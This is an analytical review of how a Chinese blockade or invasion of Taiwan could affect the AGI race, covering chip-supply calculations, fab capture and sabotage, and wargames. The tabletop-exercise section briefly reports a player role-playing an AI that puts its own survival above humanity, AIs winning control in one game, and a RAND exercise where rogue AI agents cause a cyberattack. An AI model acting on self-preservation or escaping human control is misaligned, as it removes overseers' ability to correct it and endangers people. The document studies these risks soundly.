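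Governments might also start to take AGI seriously well before anyone builds it. According to Lawfare, it is debatable whether Xi and other top Chinese leaders think AGI is imminent. Faster progress in American labs, continued export controls and heated rhetoric could convince them that it is, and Beijing might then look for ways to slow American AI down. Even a war that began over sovereignty would then be partly about AI.

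### Which chip factories survive

According to the post, a war would probably destroy Taiwan's fabs, but China's would have a good chance of surviving. An American blockade would disrupt their supplies, but the United States would probably have to bomb the fabs to stop production. It might do so, especially after the loss of TSMC's fabs, but it would have less reason to if the war weren't mainly about AI. McKinney and Harris had suggested that Taiwan could threaten mainland fabs with missiles, which would make the fabs' survival less certain.

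China's surviving fabs wouldn't necessarily put it ahead, because they can't yet compete with TSMC's. In a war, the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. It would still have TSMC's plant in Arizona and whatever Intel could produce. The author thinks America might therefore keep much of its advantage in compute, but is unsure and would like someone to model it. The Arizona plant would help less if its chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. A commenter replied that American efforts since 2022 to make the supply chain safer should shorten the disruption.

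China might also attack American fabs, perhaps by hacking them, and the United States would probably retaliate against Chinese ones. If neither country could make chips, the United States might be ahead because it already had more of them.

Published guesses at how long a war over Taiwan would delay AGI worldwide range from under two years to about fifteen. All of these texts assume some delay, but there might be little or none if AGI were only months away when war broke out, because a government at war would have strong reason to keep developing it with the chips it already had.

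### A settlement that gives China chips

A war or a blockade might end with China getting more chips than it had before. If Taiwan's fabs survived, their production would be something to bargain over. As part of a peace deal, the United States might loosen its export controls or even give China access to technology from TSMC or ASML. An American government that didn't expect AGI soon might not see this as a large concession, and might even welcome the new market for American companies.

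A settlement might therefore help Chinese AI more than conquest. In a conquest, China would probably lose the fabs, along with the cooperation of the engineers who run them and the foreign companies that maintain their machines. Under a negotiated deal, the fabs could keep working and China could buy their chips. Readers can easily miss this possibility in scenarios where China either takes TSMC or loses the chance forever.

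One blog scenario describes how such a deal might come about without an invasion. In April 2028 the Chinese navy surrounds Taiwan and threatens to seize or sink any departing ship that refuses inspection. Departing aircraft must land in mainland China for inspection before continuing, and China threatens to bomb the runways of any airport that lets one skip inspection. Taiwan complies. Its international trade falls by only about 5 percent and its air travel by 20 percent.

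This is a blockade in its methods, since the navy runs it and threatens force, but its effect is closer to a quarantine. The rule for aircraft matters especially for AI, because chips sent by air to avoid the ports would still have to land in China. China avoids taking chips that American rules forbid it to have, but hints that this restraint won't last.

After six months of talks, Taiwan recognizes Beijing as its legitimate ruler. Beijing gets an immediate veto over new laws in Taiwan, which otherwise governs itself for ten more years. After that, China takes more control, roughly as it did in Hong Kong. Near the end of the ten years, superintelligent AIs persuade most countries, including China, to adopt very different forms of government, and Taiwan's democracy no longer seems to threaten the Communist Party.

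The blogger puts the chance of a negotiated agreement without casualties at 25 percent and admits that the scenario is probably too optimistic. The scenario is deliberately vague about chips because the blogger doesn't know how access to them would change. Under the agreement, Washington would have to decide whether to keep sending Nvidia's designs and ASML's machines to factories under Chinese sovereignty. If it stopped, both sides would lose chips even without fighting.

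The assumption that Taiwan would give in so easily has weak support. The blogger judged military strength partly by drone production, using an AI search tool's guesses of more than 6 million drones a year for China and at most 10,000 for Taiwan. A reader pointed out that such figures mix small commercial drones with the large long-range ones that would matter in a battle over the sea. Ukraine, for example, makes about 2.5 million small drones a year but only 30,000 large ones.

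### Would the United States stay out?

The United States doesn't fight for Taiwan in Yitz's story or in the 2028 blockade scenario, where it only adds economic sanctions. In the world war post, it fights on several fronts and loses the one that matters most for chips. *Taiwan war timelines* leaves the American response open, and its author doesn't know whether the United States could bomb mainland China without starting a nuclear war.

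*The Latent Military Realities of the Coming Taiwan Crisis* also expects a blockade rather than an invasion, and suggests that the United States might hold back as it did in Ukraine. But it also cites a forecast from the site Metaculus that gives a 65 percent chance that the United States would respond militarily to an invasion. Taiwan differs from Ukraine in that it makes most of America's AI chips, but in Yitz's scenario the trade war has already cut off that supply.

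Specialists doubt that the United States would respond to a blockade with sanctions alone. The forecasts and scenarios von Sydow reviewed suggest that a blockade would prompt an American military response. The CSIS survey on quarantines suggests that American restraint is more plausible if China only inspects traffic. The 2028 scenario falls between these two cases, because Chinese ships threaten to sink merchant vessels, which an American president could reasonably treat as an act of war.

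### Taiwan's own moves

In these texts, Taiwan rarely changes the outcome, apart from the engineers who destroy TSMC. A commenter on *Taiwan war timelines* objected that discussions of a war often ignore what Taiwan could do. Taiwan had a secret nuclear weapons program until American pressure ended it in the late 1980s, and the commenter thinks it has the technical skill to start another. It also makes cruise missiles that, judging by their published range, could reach important targets in China such as the Three Gorges Dam. Because Taiwan has kept such programs secret before, outsiders might not know what weapons it has.

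Others replied that these options are weaker than they look. An attempt to build nuclear weapons would make a Chinese attack very likely and might lose Taiwan American support. A few primitive bombs wouldn't win a war, and they might not survive a first strike because Taiwan is so small and so close to China. Most conventional missiles couldn't break the Three Gorges Dam, which is an enormous mass of concrete. The original poster hoped that Taiwan had a credible deterrent but had read about personnel shortages, poor training and too much spending on large warships.

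Taiwan's politics may hinder its defense as much as its size does. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, August 25, 2026* describes plans for the T-Dome, a missile defense network that would include Taiwan's own Chiang Kung missiles. Making these at home would reduce Taiwan's dependence on American weapons and technical help, but the special defense budget that Taiwan's legislature passed in May did not fund the missiles. Better missile defenses might give Taiwan more time to resist an invasion, though they would do little against a blockade that relied on inspections.

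### More time or more secrecy

Yitz ends with some hope that the delay could make AI safer. Activists might persuade governments to limit new fabs until researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. Only two leaders would have to agree to the limits. After the loss of TSMC, each country would spend several years building a giant foundry, and inspectors could easily find and watch the sites, much as they do in *AI 2040*.

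The events of *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* make this treaty look difficult. China steals almost every important model and discovery from American labs and keeps A1 secret for most of 2027. It reveals A1 only because the model would be worth more to the country as a business tool. The two leaders would also have to trust each other just after one of them has conquered Taiwan.

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* reaches the opposite conclusion about safety (ASI means artificial superintelligence). In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can shut down a dangerous model because it is ahead. If an invasion destroyed Taiwan's fabs, the post argues, the United States would lose most of its lead and could no longer risk a shutdown. In one version of the post's calculation, China also steals OpenBrain's Agent-2. The United States is then three months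 ahead if the invasion happens in March 2026, and eight months ahead if it happens in November 2026. Even with an eight-month lead, a slowdown might let DeepCent overtake OpenBrain and release a dangerous AI first.

The calculation is probably too pessimistic about the American lead. In its code, OpenBrain's compute grows much more slowly after the invasion, while DeepCent's keeps growing about fivefold a year, even though China would also lose Taiwanese chips. But the basic worry doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A government that fears falling behind may not let researchers use the extra time a delay gives them.

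*Taiwan war timelines* also warns that if American or Chinese leaders came to believe in AGI during a war, they might attack each other's fabs and data centers, start secret projects modeled on the Manhattan Project, and even assassinate researchers. Safety research would get little attention, and cooperation would be very hard. The author acknowledges that enough sabotage could delay AGI significantly, but nobody would have planned the delay or be in a good position to use it.

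A smaller American lead could still help by making a treaty more likely. American leaders reject one in the race ending of *AI 2027*, and that would be harder to justify if the two countries were level. But soon after a war, each side would have good reason to suspect the other of hiding data centers, and neither would readily let in the other's inspectors. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* favors working on AI safety in public, so that developers in any country can use the results. That would help whichever side won, although researchers in a secret wartime project could read the work but would not be allowed to report whether it had failed.

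## Calculations of what losing Taiwan's chips would do to each side

In most scenarios that connect Taiwan to AGI, China's motive is that it is losing the race and could slow the United States by cutting off its chip supply. Whether this would work depends partly on how many chips each side already has, how many each could make without Taiwan, and how soon the decisive AI systems arrive.

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. Taiwan's chip industry was supposed to protect the island because an attack would disrupt supplies that China also needed, but export controls have weakened that protection. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a permanent lead in AI, they might see an attack as a way to both take the island and close the gap. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick still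 expect politics to matter more than AI in any such decision.

### When a preventive attack would make sense

On AI grounds alone, China would have reason to attack only if all of these were true:

1. China expects to fall further behind if it waits.
2. Cutting off Taiwan's chips would narrow the gap before anyone builds the decisive systems.
3. China expects a war to cost it less than losing the race.

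The more the cut-off would improve China's chances in the race, the greater the risk of war China should be willing to accept. As an invented example, suppose Chinese leaders think they have an 80 percent chance of losing, and that an attack would lower it to 70 percent. For the attack to be worthwhile, losing would have to be more than ten times as bad for them as the war. If an attack lowered the chance to 40 percent, losing would only have to be more than two and a half times as bad. Fear of losing is therefore not enough to justify an attack, which must also make losing less likely.

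There is some evidence that China is falling behind in compute. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick cite the head of Huawei's cloud business, who admitted in 2024 that China had limited computing power, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which had to delay a model because it lacked compute. They also think China's opportunity to damage American AI by cutting off Taiwan's chips is shrinking, because TSMC is building fabs and packaging plants in Arizona. They doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030, but after that a cut-off would do less damage.

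China would also have to judge how close the United States was to a breakthrough, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify a war. That judgment would be harder for a chip cut-off than for a strike on data centers, because China would have to start the cut-off years before the decisive systems arrived, when it would know least about American progress.

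In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states to go to war to secure its advantages or deny them to rivals. A blockade of Taiwan would be enough to deny chips to the United States, but China could gain chips only by capturing working factories.

### What a cut-off does to the gap

Kokotajlo and colleagues put China's AI compute in mid-2026 at 3 million H100e, or 12 percent of the world total. That leaves 22 million H100e for everyone else, 7.3 times as much.

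If Taiwan's chip supply stopped, the worst case for China's rivals would be that nobody outside China added any chips while Huawei kept producing 800,000 H100e a year. After two years, China would have 4.6 million H100e and the rest of the world would have 4.8 times as much. China would have narrowed the gap, but at that rate it would need almost 24 years from the cutoff to catch up.

A cut-off would also leave China with fewer chips. In *AI 2027*, where nobody blockades Taiwan, China has a little over 8 million H100e by August 2027, and the rest of the world has nine times as much. If a cut-off had begun in mid-2026, China would have had only about 4 million H100e, and the rest of the world a little under six times as much. China would have been less far behind in compute, but it would have had further to go to reach AGI.

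If the rest of the world adds *a* million H100e a year and China adds *c* million, the ratio after *t* years is (22 + *at*) / (3 + *ct*). The table varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Rest of world adds per year | China adds per year | Time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0 | 0.8 million | 2 years | 4.8 to 1 |
| Some production continues outside Taiwan | 4.4 million | 0.8 million | 2 years | 6.7 to 1 |
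| War halves Chinese output | 0 | 0.4 million | 2 years | 5.8 to 1 |
| China doubles its output | 0 | 1.6 million | 2 years | 3.5 to 1 |
| Decisive systems arrive within months | 0 | 0.8 million | 4 months | 6.7 to 1 |
| Cut-off lasts much longer | 0 | 0.8 million | 5 years | 3.1 to 1 |

The 4.4 million figure assumes that the rest of the world would normally have doubled its stock in a year, and that a fifth of those new chips would have come from companies other than TSMC. The figure is probably too high, because Samsung's and Intel's fabs reportedly use Taiwanese materials as well, and replacing these would take years. Still, China's rivals would need to add only about 5.9 million H100e a year, roughly a quarter of what they would have added in peacetime, to keep the ratio from falling.

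The time left before the decisive systems arrive matters most. With four months left, China would face a ratio of 6.2 to 1 even if it doubled its output, so changes in chip production make little difference. Over many years, the chips installed at the start matter less and the ratio approaches *a* divided by *c*, so the side that can build up production faster without Taiwan wins.

How the United States organizes its compute might matter more than the loss of Taiwan's chips. In *AI 2027*, officials consider having the President give the trailing companies' data centers to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent, a factor of 2.5. Two years of a complete cut-off would improve China's position by a factor of only about 1.5. If a Taiwan crisis frightened Washington into merging the American projects, China could end up further behind the leading American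 project than before. The cut-off would have to last more than five and a half years to offset the merger.

These results support the claim in the expert version of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an invasion would damage AI in the West more than in China, but not its strongest claim, that an invasion could reverse America's advantage and give China a decisive one. In *AI 2027*, China gets just over half of its new compute from Huawei, while American companies get more than 80 percent of their chips from TSMC. Chip production also held back the growth of American compute in 2026, according to CNAS (2026), which quotes an executive at the chip designer Broadcom saying that TSMC was reaching the limits of its capacity. American companies would therefore have had little spare supply to make up for a loss.

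### How much of China's supply would survive

The basic case assumes that Huawei's production is fully Chinese and that a war wouldn't disturb it. Neither is certain.

According to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes advanced chips by using ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines for processes they weren't designed for, which often leads to low and uneven yields. SMIC already owns these machines and would keep them in a war, but the war would probably end deliveries of foreign parts and visits from foreign engineers. Chinese fabs also rely on Japanese equipment. Output would probably fall gradually as machines broke down.

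Some chips credited to Chinese manufacturers may be made in Taiwan. Third parties have reportedly had Huawei's designs made at TSMC, and the Chinese government put the research firm that reported this on a list of "unreliable entities". When a trade publication claimed in December 2025 that SMIC had begun volume production of a 5-nanometer-class chip, rumors spread in China that any real 5-nanometer chips were coming from TSMC through such intermediaries. Nobody had settled the question by early 2026. If the rumors are right, a blockade would cut off some of the chips that observers credit to SMIC.

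Phones are another weak point. The Chinese company Xiaomi can still have TSMC make its phone processors, and ZTE can buy advanced ones from the American firm Qualcomm. American Affairs points out that this reduces demand on SMIC, which also has to make phone chips for Huawei. If Taiwan's chip supply stopped, more phone makers would want SMIC's wafers. The government could give priority to AI, but companies that sell phones to hundreds of millions of people would then be short of processors.

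China would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is the only company in mainland China with a well-documented path to making it in meaningful quantities. American Affairs forecasts that most of CXMT's output in 2026 will be older generations, with a limited start on HBM3 and no competitive production of the newer HBM3E. China's stockpile of foreign memory would eventually run out, and a war over Taiwan might stop any remaining trade in memory with South Korea, an American ally.

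China is reducing these dependencies. American Affairs forecasts that by 2028 every new Chinese fab will be able to use Chinese machines for about half of its equipment. It also describes the target set by Huawei's founder, about 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2028, as attainable in some areas but not all. If this forecast is right, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are right that America will depend on Taiwan until at least 2030, a cut-off would suit China better around 2028 to 2030 than in 2026. Both forecasts are uncertain, and neither accounts for AGI, which might arrive before then.

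### A forum post's estimate of the race after an invasion

The most detailed published calculation is in *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, which adapts figures from *AI 2027*. It starts in May 2025, when OpenBrain can perform 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations a month and DeepCent 7.2 × 10²⁵, about a ninth as many. The post assumes that OpenBrain's compute grows 3.4-fold a year and DeepCent's fivefold. It calculates that without a war DeepCent would catch up in January 2031, which follows from these figures.

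The post then has China invade in either March or November 2026. It assumes that both countries would have to rely on domestic chips, and that OpenBrain would get new compute at between a twelfth and an eighteenth of its previous rate. OpenBrain can respond by taking over its American rivals' compute, which multiplies its own by 2.5. DeepCent gets the same boost in May 2026, when China merges its AI projects.

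The post converts compute into progress in two ways. In the first, monthly progress is proportional to the square root of compute, because compute accounts for only about half of past progress. In the second, progress is proportional to compute, which would make sense once AIs did the research. The table shows when DeepCent's total progress catches up with OpenBrain's under the second method. The recalculated figures use the post's inputs and the steepest cut in OpenBrain's supply.

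| Invasion | OpenBrain takes rivals' compute? | Published result | Recalculated, no theft | Recalculated, with theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | Yes | 41 months | 41 months | 39 months |
| November 2026 | No | 33 months | 33 months | 28 months |
| March 2026 | Yes | 37 months | 36 months | 31 months |

The published results fit a calculation in which China never steals OpenBrain's model, but the program printed in the post includes a theft in January 2027 that raises DeepCent's total to match OpenBrain's. With the theft included, DeepCent catches up two to five months sooner. The post also dates one result to December 2028 that should be October 2028, 41 months after May 2025.

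The post reports American leads of three and eight months, which come from the square-root version, but doesn't explain how they were measured. A natural measure is how long DeepCent takes to reach a level that OpenBrain has already reached. By that measure, the printed program gives a lead of less than one month after a March invasion and at most about three months after a November one.

The errors mostly make America's position look better than the post's assumptions imply. But the program cuts OpenBrain's supply and not DeepCent's, which is a more serious error and makes America's position look worse. Just after a November invasion, DeepCent receives about five times as much new compute each month as OpenBrain. If DeepCent kept only the 53 percent of its new compute that *AI 2027* attributes to Huawei, it would catch up after about 47 months instead of 41, assuming no theft.

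Even with that correction, Chinese production grows fivefold a year during and after a war. In *AI 2027*, China's total compute only doubles in the year to mid-2026 and nearly triples in the year after. DeepCent's faster growth probably comes partly from taking over other Chinese companies' chips. If so, the post counts some of that gain twice.

The assumption also weakens the case for invading. If DeepCent's compute grew fivefold a year, it would overtake OpenBrain's by 2031 without a war, so China would gain from an attack only if it expected the decisive AI systems to arrive before then. Any argument for a preventive attack has this problem, because faster growth in Chinese production makes a cut-off more useful to China but also less necessary.

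### How long everyone would wait

Estimates of the worldwide delay differ greatly, partly because they measure different things. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report's estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion's prediction of chip production at "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". The first is an estimate of TSMC's technological lead, while the second is about replacing the volume of Taiwan's production, which would require many fabs, the machines to fill them and people who know how to run them.

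AI chip production would probably recover sooner than the chip industry as a whole, because the leading American designers of AI chips need only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge wafers. If Taiwan has 62 percent of leading-edge capacity, fabs elsewhere could in principle make more than three times as many wafers as those designers need, although the two figures may define the leading edge differently. How long the delay lasts might therefore depend on how fast other countries could build packaging plants.

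Supply could also fall without any fighting. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) points out that the risk of war alone might make companies reluctant to invest in Taiwan. China could discourage some investment by making threats, and would lose far less than it would in a blockade. But the investment might go to Arizona or Japan, and American companies would then depend less on Taiwan when a crisis came.

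### Could China run captured fabs?

The calculation so far assumes that China gains nothing from Taiwan's fabs. Suppose Taiwan would have supplied about 80 percent of the 22 million H100e that the rest of the world would have added in a year. If China captured the fabs and ran them at a tenth of that rate, it would get about 1.8 million H100e a year, more than twice Huawei's output. After two years, the rest of the world would have 2.7 times as much compute as China, instead of 4.8 times without the captured fabs.

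But even a tenth would be hard to achieve. Yadav and Reason, who studied Taiwan's options for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, note that China could use the fabs only if engineers from TSMC and ASML kept working and foreign supplies kept arriving.

Yadav and Reason think ASML's machines might not work properly for even a day without someone to manage them. ASML keeps engineers near TSMC's fabs, but it would be unlikely to send them to help an occupying army. The Dutch government already stops ASML from selling its best machines to China, and it would be very unlikely to let the company send spare parts for captured ones.

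TSMC's staff would matter just as much. Much of what they know isn't written down, such as how to work out why a process that worked last week now produces faulty chips. Some would flee and others might refuse to work. China could force people to come to a fab, but it would struggle to tell an engineer who was deliberately working slowly from one with a hard problem. SMIC engineers could replace some of them, but they have little experience with EUV machines, which export controls have kept out of China.

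Fabs also need chip designs, which TSMC gets from Nvidia and other companies that mostly use American design software. China might capture design files and photomasks, the patterned plates that transfer a circuit onto a wafer. It could then keep making existing chips for a while, but problems would be harder to fix without Nvidia's help. Every AI chip would also need high-bandwidth memory, which China already lacks.

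McKinney may be right that Chinese engineers would eventually find a good enough solution, especially as Chinese toolmakers improve, but that may be too late for a race to AGI. If China took three years to restart the fabs, capturing them would affect the race only if AGI was more than three years away. A government with that much time could also invest in its own fabs, without a war.

### Destroying, sabotaging or evacuating the fabs

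Yadav and Reason compare three ways Taiwan could make capture even less useful: destroying the fabs, sabotaging key equipment, and evacuating the people who run the fabs.

They think a threat to destroy the fabs, which McKinney and Harris proposed, would be unlikely to deter China, because Chinese leaders care far more about Taiwan than about its chips. They also doubt that Taiwan would go through with it. Destroying the fabs would wreck Taiwan's economy even if Taiwan won the war, and its chip industry might never fully recover. Japan's has struggled to regain its position since its decline in the 1990s. China could also tell the Taiwanese that it had tried to save their industry while their own government blew it up.

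Destroying Taiwan's fabs could hurt the island more by weakening American support than by damaging its economy. If American officials urged Taiwan to destroy the fabs, Taiwanese leaders might conclude that they couldn't expect much American help. Once the fabs were gone, the United States would have one less reason to fight for the island.

Sabotage could stop production without destroying the buildings. Workers could contaminate the mirrors or lasers of an EUV machine, or alter photomasks so that every chip came out faulty. Yadav and Reason consider this more credible than demolition, and Taiwanese officials seem to prefer it. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, compared the industry to a golden hen that would lay no eggs for China.

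The hard part for Taiwan is deciding when to disable the machines in its fabs. If it acts early, it damages its own industry in a war it might still win, but if it waits, Chinese troops might reach the fabs first. The government might not control the decision, since engineers could disable the machines on their own, as they do in Yitz's story. If ASML can disable its machines remotely, Taiwan could wait longer, but only while the fabs' communications still worked.

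Evacuating TSMC's engineers would remove their knowledge from Taiwan without damaging the machines. TSMC had about 73,000 employees when Yadav and Reason wrote, far too many to move during an invasion, but Taiwan might need to evacuate only those whom SMIC's engineers couldn't replace. Japan and South Korea are the obvious destinations because they are close and have chip industries. Yadav and Reason consider the plan unlikely to work. Someone would have to identify the right people in advance and hold off the invasion long enough to get them out. Taiwan would also lose production while trying to pay for a war, and some of the engineers might not return even if it won.

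Of the three, sabotage seems the most practical, because a few people could do it quickly and Taiwan might be able to repair the damage later. Evacuating engineers would be more useful to the United States, since they could help run fabs in Arizona or Japan. An evacuation would be easier during a long crisis, before any shooting, but starting one then could also convince Beijing that it would soon lose its chance.

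None of these measures would deter China if it only wanted to deny chips to the United States, because Taiwan would be doing that for it by wrecking its own fabs. The threat works only against a government that hopes to capture the industry or needs it to keep running. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* suggests that China could even sabotage captured fabs itself if American forces tried to retake the island.

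### What the war would cost

A blockade of Taiwan would cost the world economy about $2 trillion, according to a Rhodium Group estimate reported by Fortune (2023). Invezz's *A $10-trillion reckoning* (2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that an invasion could cost up to $10 trillion in the first year. Neither figure shows China's share of the loss, which its leaders would need to know.

China would be vulnerable to sanctions. Yadav and Reason put its foreign reserves at about $3.2 trillion in 2023 and thought much of this was in currencies the United States and Europe could freeze. China could retaliate by seizing about $2.1 trillion of foreign investment in the country, though other governments could then seize up to $2.75 trillion that Chinese investors held abroad. They expected sanctions to hurt both sides but doubted a large coalition could sustain them for long, because even some American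 partners refused to join the sanctions on Russia.

These losses might not deter Beijing. Defense Priorities, which favors easing tensions with China, argues that Beijing may accept enormous economic costs if unification is otherwise at risk. But that is a reason to fight over Taiwan itself, and for AI to be the motive, losing the AI race would have to seem as bad as losing Taiwan. Chinese leaders might think so if they believed that American superintelligence could bring down their government, as the General Secretary does in *AI 2027*.

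Even then, China would have easier ways to close the gap. In the basic case, two years without Taiwan's chips reduce the ratio from 7.3 to 4.8. China could reach the same ratio by adding 1.6 million H100e if its rival added none, and in *AI 2027* it adds 1.5 million in a single year without a war. A cut-off would have the advantage of slowing the rival's growth, but China would lose its own foreign supply. One forum commenter argued that a government that really believed in an intelligence explosion would use diplomacy to obtain more chips and put its money into AI.

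## What players do in wargames and tabletop exercises

Judging by the compute figures in *AI 2027*, cutting off Taiwan's chips would usually do little to help China win a race to AGI. But governments can misjudge their chances, misread each other or act out of fear. Wargames and tabletop exercises explore this by having people play leaders and decide what to do as a crisis unfolds.

AI race exercises begin with a breakthrough in AI and let the players decide whether to involve Taiwan, so they can show whether people who are losing the race think of attacking Taiwan. Military wargames begin with a Chinese move against Taiwan and usually leave AGI out. They show how such an attack might go.

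### How the AI Futures exercise works

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has run its own exercise more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. A session takes about four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists.

The exercise starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the weights and is running its own copy. The team chose this date because it considers it the last point in the story that comes close to a robust prediction. The team doubts that any government would intervene significantly before then, and expects governments to consider "extreme moves" afterward.

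*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a session that starts in January 2028. Players act as the US government, the leading AI company's executives and safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months of the scenario, so a session of three to four hours covers between six months and two years. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and decides whether contested actions succeed, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain.

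The players don't decide how fast AI improves. In the session that Adler describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AIs improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, and a member of the *AI 2027* team facilitated. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. He got an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

The Montreal list of roles doesn't include Taiwan. If China attacked, the facilitator would presumably have to decide much of the outcome, including whether the island surrendered, whether its engineers disabled the fabs and how many chips still got out.

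### What the players did about Taiwan

In a one-sentence summary of the results, the AI Futures Project says that every game has cyberattacks, "sometimes Taiwan gets invaded", and a few games escalate to a third world war. It gives no counts, doesn't mention blockades, and doesn't explain when the invasions happened, why players chose them, whether the fabs survived or whether the United States fought. Invasions seem to be more common than world wars, so some presumably didn't escalate that far.

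About 25 exercises informed *AI 2027*, where China prepares to invade Taiwan in one ending but doesn't invade in either. Two endings can't include everything that happened in 25 games, so readers can't tell from them how often, if ever, players invaded. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* asked the *AI 2027* team to publish the rules and to revise its compute forecast to allow for the loss of Taiwan's chips.

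*AI 2027* also influences the exercise, which takes its starting point and pace of AI progress from the scenario. A game that ends the same way is therefore not independent evidence for the scenario.

One player has described in more detail a session of a variant called "Optimal China". The person playing China was competent and worried about AI, and considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The AIs won easily. The player concluded that even if China put everything into closing the compute gap, it would have nothing to offer a United States that was ahead and didn't worry about losing control. In an earlier game with the same player, the United States proposed a pause. China accepted because it otherwise expected to lose the race, and humans won easily. As in *AI 2040*, a treaty was possible when the leading country wanted one.

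Taiwan became important in the "Optimal China" game even though nobody reported an attack on it. Non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centers that held much of the world's stock of AI chips, so a month of Taiwan's production made up a larger share of the remaining compute. For example, suppose chipmakers normally add 6 percent to the world's stock each month. If missiles destroyed four fifths of the stock but no fabs, a month's production would add 30 percent.

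This weakens the argument that Taiwan hardly matters once superintelligence is only months away, because that argument assumes installed chips will keep running. If each side attacked the other's data centers, as the Pentagon plans to do in *AI 2027*, who could rebuild first would depend on new chips. The fabs would then be worth capturing, or destroying to keep them from the enemy, even very late in the race.

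Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly in that game, mainly by pushing for a deal earlier. But the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act. The late start also makes a blockade unattractive, since players can't start one in 2026. If few players choose a blockade, that may reflect the starting date more than Chinese intentions.

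### Intelligence Rising and RAND's exercises

Intelligence Rising is an older game in which teams play governments and AI companies. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues studied it using the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers report that this concern has grown over time.

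Players chose preventive attacks even though no script required them to, which is the best evidence from games for the motive that Taiwan scenarios give China. But that motive applies to any government that falls behind, and a player could act on it by attacking a data center instead of Taiwan.

The choice of player also matters. In one session, China secretly spent heavily from the first round and gained a powerful advantage in hacking. The United States spent six years organizing an international agreement that stopped most research on more capable AI. The person playing China had played before, while others were still learning the rules. China's aggressive start may therefore reflect that player's experience with the game more than anything about China.

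*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organization. In each run, participants playing senior US officials had two hours to respond to a massive cyberattack. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. The scenario wasn't about Taiwan. Nobody played China, so the exercise can't show what Beijing would do.

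It found that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. If a cyberattack shut down TSMC's fabs during an AI race, American officials would have the same problem deciding whom to blame. They might retaliate against China for something an AI did, or hesitate while China prepared a blockade.

### An invasion in 2026

The best-known military wargame about Taiwan does not include AGI. CSIS ran 24 games of a Chinese invasion set in 2026 and published the results in 2023 as *The First Battle of the Next War*. The designers based the combat rules on military history and research so that similar decisions would lead to similar results across games. They then varied assumptions such as how much help Japan would give.

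In most of the games, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but suffered heavy losses. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships, and about 3,200 of its troops died in three weeks. China lost about 10,000 troops and nearly 140 major ships. Taiwan remained self-governing, but the war devastated its economy. A failed invasion might therefore cut off the supply of AI chips about as thoroughly as a successful one.

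The designers, rather than the American players, decided whether the United States would enter the war. They assumed it would fight in every game except one, in which Taiwan fought alone and lost. The games are therefore good evidence that Taiwan's survival depends on American forces, but they don't show whether an American president would send them. Yitz's story, in which the United States stays out and China takes the island, is consistent with the game in which Taiwan fought alone.

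### A blockade

CSIS followed this with 26 games about a blockade, published in 2025 as *Lights Out?*. In most games, the designers fixed how far each side could escalate, from boarding merchant ships to a wider war, and in the rest they let the players choose. CSIS estimated that without deliveries Taiwan would run out of natural gas in about ten days, coal in seven weeks and oil in 20 weeks, so the chip fabs could lose power early unless the government gave them priority.

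CSIS concluded that a blockade would be costly and risky for China. It creates pressure to escalate that is hard to contain, and many people die even when supplies get through. In the blog scenario about a 2028 blockade, these problems don't arise because Taiwan complies at once. If Taiwan refused and ships tried to get through under armed escort, China would have to let them pass or open fire.

These results also make a chip cut-off look riskier for China. A blockade intended as a limited way to slow American AI could become a war in which China lost much of its navy, and perhaps its own fabs.

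### Three crises judged by specialists

In *Deterrence Failure in a Cross-Strait Conflict*, Boyd, Gady and Nouwens (2023) of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London wrote three crisis scenarios in which China uses force. They asked a group of specialists whether the governments' behavior was plausible. Nobody played the scenarios as a game, so the specialists were judging stories whose openings Boyd and colleagues had already chosen.

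| Year | Why China acts | Advantage in new technology | Would the US intervene? | China's military action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | A Chinese aircraft carrier sinks off Taiwan, and the Chinese public blames Taiwan | Neither side | Probably | Blockade |
| 2032 | China expects its position to get worse | United States | Yes | Full-scale invasion |
| 2037 | A confident new leader wants to settle the dispute | China | Perhaps not | Missile and air strikes |

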